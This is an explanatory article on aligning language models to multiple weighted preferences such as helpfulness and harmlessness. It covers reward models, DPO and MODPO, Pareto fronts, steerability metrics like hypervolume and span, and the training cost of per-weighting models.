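# Training cost and steerability in aligning language models to diverse preferences

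## What does it mean to align a model to many preferences?

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model so that its answers can fit different balances between conflicting qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. The field exists because developers usually train a model toward one balance and then release it to people who want different ones. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first popular chat assistants. Much of its mathematics comes from multi-objective optimisation, the older study of choices in which doing better on one goal means doing worse on another.

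Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model whose prompt states how much weight to give each preference, in percentages. They asked it "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", a question from BeaverTails, a dataset used in safety research. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, turkeys, elk, bear and several others. With the weight split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local law and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, the reply contained only an apology and a refusal.

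Two people might ask that question and want different answers. A licensed hunter planning for the autumn wants the plain list. A teacher who has set up the same model for a class of ten-year-olds would prefer the refusal, or at least the warnings. Both preferences are reasonable, but no single reply satisfies both.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

For training purposes, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Preference training changes these probabilities. Suppose that before this training the model gives the plain list with probability 0.6, the list with legal advice with probability 0.3, and the refusal with probability 0.1. (These numbers, like the scores further down, are made up for illustration.)

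The developer needs a score to know which way to shift them. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y). People rarely agree on absolute scores, so the training data consist of pairs of responses from which a rater has picked the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A developer who cares about two objectives can fit two reward models, one on comparisons of helpfulness and one on comparisons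 of harmlessness.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps in RLHF. The developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons between responses and fits a reward model to them, and finally samples responses from the model, scores them with the reward model, and updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Each score applies to a whole response, which suits qualities like tone or caution that don't depend on any single word. Lambert also considers RLHF far more expensive than instruction tuning alone, which matters when a developer has to repeat the process.

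The reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is reliable mainly on text similar to its training data. A policy trained hard enough to maximize the reward will drift toward strange, poorly written responses that still score highly. Developers therefore add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from those of the starting model. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could end up giving the same high-reward answer to everything.

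With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. These factors are close together when β is large, but when β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response.

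Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts this formula to express the rewards in terms of the best policy. The reward r equals β times the logarithm of π*/π_ref, plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels, and Rafailov and colleagues could fit the policy directly to the pairs. Each update makes the better response more probable and the worse one less so, with a larger step where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO still involves a trade-off between objectives, which the labeller settles for each pair, for example by marking the plain list as better or worse than the refusal.

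Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for either kind of training. The developer freezes a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters made it feasible to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. Adapters are also small enough to keep several side by side, and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses one per objective over a single frozen base model.

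### The weighted objective, and why training fixes the weights

The hunter and the teacher might agree entirely on how helpful and how harmless each reply is. They disagree about how much each score should count. A weighting w expresses that as a list of non-negative numbers summing to 1, so a hunter who puts 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness values a reply at

w·r(x, y) = 0.9 · r_helpful(x, y) + 0.1 · r_harmless(x, y)

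Collapsing several scores into one weighted average in this way is linear scalarisation. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[w·r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, write the same thing with (1 − α) in front of the reward and α in front of the KL term, which amounts to β = α/(1 − α).

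The learning algorithm needs one number per response, so the developer multiplies the scores by the weights w and adds them up. This sum is the training signal that changes the model's parameters. Nothing in the finished model corresponds to w, and the model doesn't accept a new weighting as input, so a developer who trained on the hunter's weighting has to train again to serve the teacher. Wang and colleagues point out that the strength of the KL penalty is also fixed during training, and that developers often find a good weighting only after several expensive runs.

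The problem extends beyond reinforcement learning. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, note that supervised fine-tuning learns toward a single best response and preference optimisation toward a single label per pair, so each also builds in one balance of preferences. Often nobody writes that balance down, and it comes from the mixture of training data or from what the raters took "better" to mean. He and colleagues describe the standard pipeline as implicitly committing to one average preference that the developer chose.

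A user can still ask an ordinary model to be careful, but such requests may have little effect without special training. Lee and colleagues found that stating percentages in the prompt of their untrained base model barely changed its responses.

### The Pareto front

The table gives illustrative scores out of 10 for five possible replies to the hunting question, to show which replies a weighting can and cannot select. The last three columns give the weighted sums, with the weight on helpfulness listed first.

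| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain list of animals | 9 | 3 | **8.4** | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| B: list with advice on law and licences | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| C: refusal | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.0 | **8.2** |
| D: "it depends where you live", nothing more | 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| E: no animals, a pointer to the wildlife agency | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

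B scores higher than D on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so B dominates D, and nobody who cares about these two scores has a reason to want D. No reply dominates A, B, C or E, because any reply that scores higher than one of them on one objective scores lower on the other. Those four make up the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In research papers, the points on such a front are usually whole policies, each placed by its average scores over a set of test prompts.

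The hunter's weighting selects A, the even one selects B, and a teacher who puts 0.9 on harmlessness gets C. The refusal (C) scores highest when helpfulness has a weight below 0.25, the plain list (A) when that weight is above two thirds, and B in between. Moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing, while a small change across 0.25 turns a refusal into a list. A perfect optimiser would behave this way, so a model can respond abruptly or barely at all to a change in weighting without having been badly trained. He and colleagues found something similar in a toy game where a fisherman divides his time between fishing and gathering wood. When they trained with nine weightings from 0.1 to 0.9, one of the two goals dominated the solutions.

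The KL penalty smooths the steps. If we leave out D and E and use the starting probabilities from before (0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C), the formula for the best policy with even weighting raises the probability of B to only 35% at β = 5. It reaches 56% at β = 1 and exceeds 99.9% at β = 0.1. Two models trained on the same weighting but with different β can therefore differ a good deal in how often they give the response that the weighting favors.

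Reply E is on the Pareto front, but no weighting selects it. It comes closest at a helpfulness weight of 0.25, where it scores 6.75 and B and C tie at 7. A weighted sum can't select a point that lies inside the straight line between two others, and E lies slightly inside the line from B to C. Missing E matters less if only average scores count, because a policy that refuses two times in three and otherwise gives B would average 3 on helpfulness and 8.3 on harmlessness, which is better than E. But that policy never gives E, so it doesn't help a teacher who wanted E every time.

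Conversely, Lee and colleagues recall the standard result that a policy maximising a weighted sum lies on the Pareto front if every weight is positive. This can fail if a weight is zero. If all the weight were on harmlessness, a rude refusal scoring 0 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness would tie with C, even though C dominates it.

These weightings mean little unless the scores have comparable scales and the objectives conflict. If every harmlessness score in the table were multiplied by ten, the "even" weighting would select the refusal. Gupta and colleagues rescale their rewards to run roughly from 0 to 1, and Karouzos and Aletras standardise each reward across a group of sampled responses before applying the weights. The objectives conflicted little in Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, where one reward model scored whether a summary gave the main point briefly and another scored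 whether it added anything unsupported. The two scores were almost independent, which left little trade-off to trace.

### One averaged answer or a steerable model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, treat this kind of control as part of pluralistic alignment, their term for building systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. They distinguish three ways of doing this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so the hunter and the teacher would both get a reply covering game animals, the law and perhaps the case against hunting. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a stated attribute or perspective, so the hunter and the teacher can get different replies.

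They contrast all three with the assumption in RLHF that a model should fit the average human preference, which treats disagreement between people as noise. In the hunting example, suppose half the raters strongly prefer the plain list to the refusal and half strongly prefer the reverse. The Bradley-Terry model can only express this even split by giving both replies the same score, just as it would if every rater were indifferent. Training then leaves the replies' relative odds where the starting model had them.

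Sorensen and colleagues define steering between objectives to mean that a model steered to a given weighting should score at least as well on that weighted sum as the same model steered to any other weighting. A change in the output is therefore not enough. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same standard to steerable pluralism in general, with fidelity to the stated condition as the central criterion. If the teacher's setting produced a shorter list of animals with no warnings, the output would have changed without meeting the teacher's request.

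Control by weighting is a narrow form of steerable pluralism. It assumes that someone has built a reward model for each objective and that the user can say how much weight each should get. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts reward models adapted to a particular user's preferences, and steering toward the outlook of a particular culture. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a deeper objection: many philosophers hold that some values cannot be traded against one another at any rate, and a weighted sum cannot represent that view.

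Who sets the weights also matters. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a request for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, followed by a question about making a bomb. Few developers would let an anonymous user set the harmlessness weight to zero. Sorensen and colleagues accordingly argue for customisation within guardrails, and in practice users may be able to choose from only part of the possible range of weights.

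### Three routes and a suspected trade-off

Developers have three broad ways to serve both the hunter and the teacher. In per-weighting training, they train and keep a separate model for each weighting on offer, maximising the objective under that weighting. In post-hoc combination, they train a few models, typically one per objective, and mix the models' parameters or predictions to suit each request. The third way is to train a single conditioned model on many weightings in one run. The model then takes the weighting as an input, either as text in the prompt or as a setting for some of its parameters.

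Training a separate model for each weighting is the natural baseline, since each model is trained for exactly the weighting it will be used for, but total training compute grows with every weighting added. Methods that use less compute risk fitting some weightings less well. Mixed models have usually not been trained on the intermediate weightings, and a conditioned model has to fit every weighting with one shared set of parameters.

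Gupta and colleagues state that existing approaches are either expensive to train or do not steer behaviour enough. Wang and colleagues help to make this more precise by distinguishing two ways a method can change a Pareto front. It can push the front outward, so that replies get better at each weighting, or stretch it, so that replies differ more between weightings. A method that is cheap to train could push the front outward without stretching it, and so give the hunter and the teacher the same fairly good list with the same advice about licences.

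Some recent results suggest otherwise. Lee and colleagues report that their single prompt-conditioned model had the lowest training cost in their comparison and the best front on most tasks, matching or beating separate models trained for each weighting. Karouzos and Aletras report that one run with jointly trained adapters gave a wider range of scores than any conditioned model they compared it with. Both teams tested their own methods against baselines they set up themselves. It is an empirical question whether a developer who trains once gives up steerability, and if so, how much and at which weightings.

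## How is steerability measured?

Wang and colleagues call pushing a front outward Pareto-dominance and stretching it steerability. They say one model dominates another if its weighted score, after subtracting the KL penalty, is at least as high at every weighting that matters. They describe a steerable front as spread out and evenly spaced, and they judge this mainly from the plotted curves.

One of their experiments shows that a front can be good without being wide. They trained summarisation models on two rewards, one for whether the article supports the summary and one for word overlap with a reference summary. A model that read the weighting in its prompt and a model that used the weighting to mix its parameters both had better fronts than a post-hoc combination of single-objective models. But the prompted model's results bunched together, and only the parameter-mixing model had a wide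 front. In a similar test with a policy of only 60 million parameters, the prompted model's results all fell on a single point.

Plots are enough to compare three or four Pareto fronts. For larger comparisons, researchers summarize each front with a few metrics, and the choice of metrics can determine which method ranks first.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is a popular measure. With two objectives, each result on the plot is one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a reference point that is worse than any result. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, it is a volume.

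Suppose two methods are scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference point is (0, 0). Method A scores (0.9, 0.3) with all the weight on helpfulness, (0.6, 0.6) with even weights and (0.3, 0.9) with all the weight on harmlessness. The rectangles between the reference point and these scores cover a total area of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54. Method B scores (0.74, 0.74) whatever the weights, so its single rectangle has an area of 0.74² ≈ 0.55. Method B therefore gets the higher result, even though it would give the same reply to users with different preferences.

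This result is defensible, because Method B has the higher weighted score for everyone except people who put more than about 73% of the weight on one objective, who do better with A. But it means that a high hypervolume is not evidence of control.

With real models, a method that can't be steered can also have a higher hypervolume than one that can. Karouzos and Aletras tested DynamicRW, which adjusts the reward weights during training and produces one fixed policy, on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B was 0.732, compared with 0.684 for Preference Vector, which combines separately trained parameter changes and does respond to the weighting.

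The ranking also depends on the reference point. If we move it from (0, 0) to (−0.1, −0.1), Method A beats Method B by 0.73 to 0.71, because a lower reference point gives more credit to extreme results. Karouzos and Aletras fix theirs in advance by rescaling the rewards so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1. Lee and colleagues instead take the lowest score that any method in the comparison gets on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range. Under that rule, B beats A by 0.25 to 0.17 if they are the only two methods. If we add a third method that scores (0, 0) at some weighting, A beats B by 0.71 to 0.69, even though the results of A and B are unchanged.

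The number of weightings tested also affects hypervolume. If we queried Method A at eleven weightings and the results were evenly spaced along the same straight line, its hypervolume would rise from 0.54 to 0.61, because more rectangles would fill in the gaps. Karouzos and Aletras test their conditioned models at eleven weightings but compare them with sets of five separately trained models. This mismatch alone could account for some of the difference in hypervolume.

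Researchers nonetheless use hypervolume to summarise steerability. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models that take their preferences from a few examples, and varies how many of those examples favour answering over refusing. The version built on Llama-3.2-3B covered a wide range of balances between answering and refusing. The version built on Qwen3-4B was accurate about both at some settings, and its hypervolume was consistently higher. This supports the paper's conclusion that the Qwen version achieves a better trade-off under the same steering mechanism, but it doesn't show which version a user could steer further.

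### Span, non-dominated settings and reversals

Besides hypervolume, Karouzos and Aletras report span, reversals, the number of non-dominated settings, and an average of the weighted scores that they call alignment. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective as the weighting varies. A reversal is a step at which an objective's weight goes up and its mean score goes down. The number of non-dominated settings is how many of a model's distinct results are not matched or beaten on every objective by another of its results.

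The table compares Methods A and B with three altered versions of A. The reversed version gives the harmless reply to people who ask for the helpful one. The switch version has no setting between the two extremes. The version with a poor end loses helpfulness at the harmless extreme without becoming more harmless. In cells with two numbers, helpfulness comes first. The last three columns use weighted scores.

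| Method | Results at 1/0, 0.5/0.5, 0/1 | Hypervolume | Span | Non-dominated | Reversals | Mean weighted score | Worst weighted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6), (0.3, 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.6, 0.6 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | (0.74, 0.74) each time | 0.55 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| A reversed | (0.3, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6), (0.9, 0.3) | 0.54 | 0.6, 0.6 | 3 | 2, 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
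| A as a switch | (0.9, 0.3), (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A with a poor end | (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6), (0.1, 0.9) | 0.48 | 0.8, 0.6 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Span correctly shows that Method B is not steerable. But it has the same value for A, A reversed and the switch, because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. It is largest for the version with a poor end, even though that version is never better than A and is sometimes worse.

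Karouzos and Aletras encountered this problem in a task that combined maths problems with instructions about format. On the largest model, accuracy varied by 0.767 under HoE, a method that routes requests among separately trained adapters, and by 0.483 under LambdaMix, their own method. HoE's range was wider mainly because its accuracy fell lower. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, HoE solved at most 23% of the problems at its least accurate setting, while LambdaMix still solved 47% when all the weight was on following the instructions. HoE also had the lower hypervolume.

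Span also picks up noise, because it can't be negative and random variation between settings can only push it above zero. In a third task, models rewrote online comments to hide personal details about the writer, and a second model judged whether the details still showed. The prompt-conditioned version of Qwen3.5-9B had a span of 0.009 on hiding the details, which is one comment out of the 111 in the test set.

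A small span may also be due to the objectives rather than the method. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measured how often objectives conflict in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities. Correctness and coherence mostly rose and fell together, so no method could trade much of one for the other. Brevity had by far the highest conflict rate. Spans are therefore comparable only when they are measured on the same pair of objectives with the same reward models.

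The count of non-dominated settings does not measure how far apart the settings are, so it can be high even when they differ very little. On the largest model in the helpfulness and harmlessness test, TIES, a method for merging separately trained adapters, produced ten non-dominated settings out of eleven, while prompt conditioning produced four. But the prompt-conditioned model had a higher hypervolume and about three and a half times the span on harmlessness.

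Counting reversals detects the reversed version of A, which span and the non-dominated count do not. However, a model also has no reversals if its scores never change. In the rewriting task on the largest model, a conditioned method called PRISM had no reversals on hiding personal details because its score was identical at all eleven weightings. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each drop. Eleven settings make ten steps, so a model whose scores varied only at random would have about five reversals per objective. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all four conditioned baselines had five or six per objective, which suggests that the weighting had little systematic effect on their scores.

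None of these numbers directly measures the even spacing that Wang and colleagues wanted. Even a perfect optimiser may not produce this spacing, as the hunting example showed, and Lee and colleagues cite an old result from multi-objective optimisation for the same point.

### Scores that use the requested weighting

Hypervolume and span ignore which weighting produced which result. Lee and colleagues use three measures that take it into account. If J(w) is the list of mean scores when a user requests weighting w, the weighted score is s(w) = w·J(w), and the measures are:

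- inner product: the mean of s(w) over all the tested weightings (the same as Karouzos and Aletras's alignment, apart from any rescaling of the scores)
- minimum scalarised return: the lowest s(w), which belongs to the worst-served weighting
- preference gap: the highest s(w) minus the lowest

Reversing A's settings halves the inner product from 0.80 to 0.40. The inner product also ranks A above B, unlike hypervolume. But it doesn't change when the middle setting disappears, because (0.6, 0.6) lies on the straight line between the two extremes and all three points score the same under even weights. It doesn't reflect the poor end either, because helpfulness has zero weight there.

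The minimum scalarised return shows whether a method raises the average by serving some users badly. Method B has by far the best minimum. A developer who worries most about the worst-served user may be right to prefer it for that reason, but this metric doesn't measure steerability either.

The preference gap is the hardest of the three measures to interpret. Lee and colleagues warn that it is also small when a model ignores the weighting, and they read it together with the minimum and the front. Even a perfect optimiser can have a large gap, because someone who cares about one objective is usually easier to satisfy than someone who wants both. The best achievable weighted score is a convex function of the weighting, so at even weights it can never exceed the average of its values at the two extremes. Method A's gap of 0.30 could be the best achievable with those objectives.

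These measures can disagree completely on the same results. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, Panacea, which feeds the weighting into the adapter's parameters, had the highest inner product of the five methods they tabulated, but also the lowest hypervolume, the lowest minimum and the largest gap. Its weighted score ranged from about −0.6 at its worst weighting to 2.5 at its best, and the high scores raised the average.

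Wang and colleagues also had another model judge the summaries. They generated summaries with most of the weight on the reward that favoured brevity, and asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra which of two methods had produced the more concise one. Then they moved most of the weight to the other reward and asked which summary was better. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first summary. This avoids relying on the reward models used in training, but it doesn't compare the same method's summaries at different weightings, so a model that ignored the weights could win both comparisons by always writing short, excellent summaries.

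### A benchmark for steering

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a common test in 2024, which they call a trade-off steerable benchmark. It needs a set of objectives and a set F of trade-off functions, each of which turns a model's scores on the objectives into one number. A function can be a weighted sum, or simply the score on one objective. The tester steers the model toward each function f in F, scores the steered model M_f with that same function, and adds up the results:

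Σ f(M_f), summed over every f in F

When the functions are weighted sums, this total is Lee and colleagues' inner product before they divide it by the number of weightings. Method A gets 2.40 on the three weightings in the table, B gets 2.22 and A reversed gets 1.20. The total still mixes steering with general quality, as Sorensen and colleagues intended, and a fixed model at (0.81, 0.81) would score 2.43, more than A.

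Their separate definition of a steerable model requires only that no other setting beat M_f on f, so Method B passes even though all its settings tie. Subtracting the total that the model's best single setting would get across all weightings from the model's actual total would isolate the effect of steering. Any one of A's settings would get 1.80, so steering adds 0.60. It adds nothing for B and lowers the reversed version's total by 0.60. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Karouzos and Aletras report this difference, but anyone with the scores at each weighting could calculate it.

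In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) still found none and adapted two existing datasets: the Moral Integrity Corpus, which applies moral rules of thumb to dialogue, and HelpSteer2, which was built for training reward models. Each question comes with several responses that people have already rated on the relevant attributes. The datasets can therefore test whether a system prefers the right response for a given target, but not how well it writes one.

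*AI Steerability 360* (2026) is a software toolkit for comparing steering methods on tasks and metrics the user chooses. Its example steers a small model's attention toward the instructions in a prompt, at increasing strengths. Quality fell as the steering grew stronger, and beyond a strength of about 10 to 15 the model also became worse at following the instructions. A test at only two or three strengths could easily have missed that.

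Recent comparisons don't use a shared benchmark, though one may exist. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* built its tests from existing datasets in September 2026. Lee et al. and Karouzos and Aletras each chose their own prompts, reward models and reference points. The best hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness is 10.59 in one of these two papers and 0.87 in the other, but these figures don't show which model is better.

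## Why is training one model for each weighting expensive?

The most direct form of per-weighting training is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which repeats ordinary RLHF with a different weighted sum each time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the procedure. The developer fits one reward model per objective and keeps these for the whole project. The rest is a loop:

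1. Fix a weighting w, for example 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness.
2. Sample responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy.
3. Score each response on every objective, add up the scores using the weights in w, and subtract the KL penalty.
4. Update the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, then return to step 2 until the scores level off.
5. Store the finished model, go back to the starting model, and repeat from step 1 with the next weighting.

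The policy changes with every update, so the developer has to keep generating new responses throughout steps 2 to 4. PPO, a common algorithm for this, also trains a value function, an extra network that predicts how well a response will score. Only the reward models can be reused for the next weighting. A response sampled while training the hunter's model comes from a policy already shifting toward the hunter's weighting, so it is poorly suited to training the teacher's model.

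### Counting the runs

If the developer offers weights in steps of 0.1, each weighting divides ten tenths among K objectives. There are C(K+9, 10) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table gives the number of weightings, and therefore of training runs, for three step sizes.

| Objectives | Steps of 0.2 | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
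| 2 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 56 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 | 10,626 |

The number of models grows exponentially only in some cases. Halving the step between weights roughly doubles the number for two objectives and at most quadruples it for three. With the step fixed at 0.1, going from K to K+1 objectives multiplies the number by (K+10)/K, which is 6 from two objectives to three, 3.5 from four to five, and 2 from ten to eleven. Because this factor shrinks as objectives are added, the growth is not exponential when the step is fixed.

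The number of training runs does grow exponentially if the grid gets finer as objectives are added. A finer grid is useful because, with ten objectives and steps of 0.1, the only weighting that includes all ten is an even split. If the step is instead half the weight each objective gets in an even split, two objectives need 5 runs, five need 1,001, and ten need about 10 million.

Researchers limit the number of models they train by using few objectives and coarse grids of weightings. Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and at four weightings for each pair of objectives in a question-answering task. For three objectives, they varied the weights in steps of one third, which gives ten weightings.

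### Does every weighting need its own run?

In the hunting example, eleven training runs with a perfect optimiser and no KL penalty would produce only three different models, one for each reply that scores highest under at least one weighting.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use this kind of redundancy to reduce the number of training runs. They prove that a model trained for one weighting is nearly optimal for nearby weightings. If no weight differs by more than δ between two weightings, using the model trained for one on the other lowers the weighted score by at most 2δ times R_max, the largest total reward (ignoring signs) that any policy can get across all the objectives. With two objectives and a grid of weightings in steps of 0.1, every weighting is within 0.05 of one on the grid, so the loss is at most a tenth of R_max.

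Their method, PALM, also checks before each run whether the existing models are already good enough. The hunting scores show how such a check can work. Suppose a developer has trained three models. The one trained only for helpfulness gives the plain list, which scores 9 at that weighting. The one trained only for harmlessness refuses, which also scores 9 at its own weighting, and the one trained at even weights gives the list with advice, which scores 7. The best achievable weighted score is a convex function of the weighting, so at a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness, halfway between even weights and helpfulness alone, it can't exceed 8, the average of 7 and 9. The plain list already scores 7.5 there, so another run could gain at most half a point. The same calculation shows that at every weighting, at least one of the three models comes within 1 point of the best possible score, so a developer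 who accepts that shortfall can stop after three runs.

Kim and colleagues also argue against evenly spaced grids. Someone who wants weights of 0.95 and 0.05 gets a model trained at 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the weight on the second objective. PALM therefore spaces its weightings by ratio, with a cut-off near zero. For d objectives, it returns at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

models, where μ and α set the relative and absolute tolerances. This limit is exponential in the number of objectives but not in the fineness of the tolerances. It is also very loose. If we set μ to 0.05 and α to 0.01, which allows a relative shortfall of up to 10% plus an absolute one, the limit is about 1,100 models for two objectives and over 900,000 for three. The practical case for PALM is therefore its experiments, in which its sets of models generally came closer to the best achievable scores than evenly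 spaced or random sets of the same size.

Other methods also choose weightings as they go. *SURF* (2026) picks them so that the results spread evenly along the front. It describes an older method, Optimistic Linear Support, as a standard baseline for choosing weights adaptively. These methods all reduce the number of training runs, but the developer still trains a separate model for each chosen weighting.

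### Multi-objective DPO makes each run cheaper

Zhou and colleagues instead reduce the cost of each training run. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), extends DPO to a weighted sum of rewards. It needs preference pairs for one objective and a reward model for each of the others.

Take pairs labelled for helpfulness and a reward model for harmlessness, and let w be the weight on helpfulness. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, define

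d = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]

m = r_harmless(x, y⁺) − r_harmless(x, y⁻)

The first quantity is how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred response. The second is the margin, the amount by which that response is more harmless. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( (β·d − (1 − w)·m) / w )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. Ordinary DPO has −log σ(β·d), so MODPO adds only the margin and the weights.

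The formula follows from the DPO identity, by which β·d for the best policy equals the difference in total reward between the two responses. The total reward here is the weighted sum, so subtracting the harmlessness part and dividing by w leaves the difference in helpfulness, which the labels describe.

Suppose a rater marks the plain list as more helpful than the list that includes legal advice. In the earlier table, the plain list scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 4 points lower on harmlessness. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone would push β·d toward 2. At even weights, MODPO pushes it toward 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the list with advice gains probability even though the rater found the plain list more helpful. With the hunter's weights, the target is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so the plain list gains probability.

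MODPO trains on responses already in the dataset, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't have to generate anything during training, and there is no value function to train. The developer can also fit the harmlessness reward model once and reuse it for every weighting. The loss divides by w, the weight on helpfulness, so w can't be exactly zero. For that weighting, the developer can use a model trained on harmlessness with ordinary DPO.

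In theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same best policy at each weighting. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, which they relabelled with two existing reward models so they could score the results by the same standard. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a safe response that is easy to find through reinforcement learning. MODPO also did better in the question-answering task, including with three objectives.

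"Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment: Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization" claims that MODPO needs a third of the compute that MORLHF does. This figure compares the GPU time to train one model. MODPO's second stage still trains a model for each weighting, so the saving applies to each run and leaves the number of runs unchanged. The 66 MODPO runs for three objectives therefore use as much compute as 22 MORLHF runs, twice the 11 that MORLHF needs for the full grid with two objectives.

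### Predicting which objectives conflict

A developer could save many more runs by finding out in advance that two objectives don't need separate weights. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to predict this that need little compute. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs in the training data for which the two objectives favour different responses. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on answers to a set of prompts, written by a model trained only to imitate good responses. A low conflict rate or a high correlation suggests that one model can improve on both objectives at once.

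They paired helpfulness with each of four other qualities that people had rated in HelpSteer and three that GPT-4 had rated in UltraFeedback. For verbosity they trained once toward longer answers and once toward shorter ones, so there were eight settings in all. They then trained MODPO models at five or six weightings per setting and compared their scores on 400 prompts with those of the starting model.

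| Dataset and second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
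| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

The predictions worked well on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weighting, while brevity traded off against helpfulness, as expected from its conflict rate. The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, where only two of the five pairs with a high correlation and a fairly low conflict rate improved together. Tsoi and Dönmez don't give an overall accuracy, and eight settings are too few for a meaningful one.

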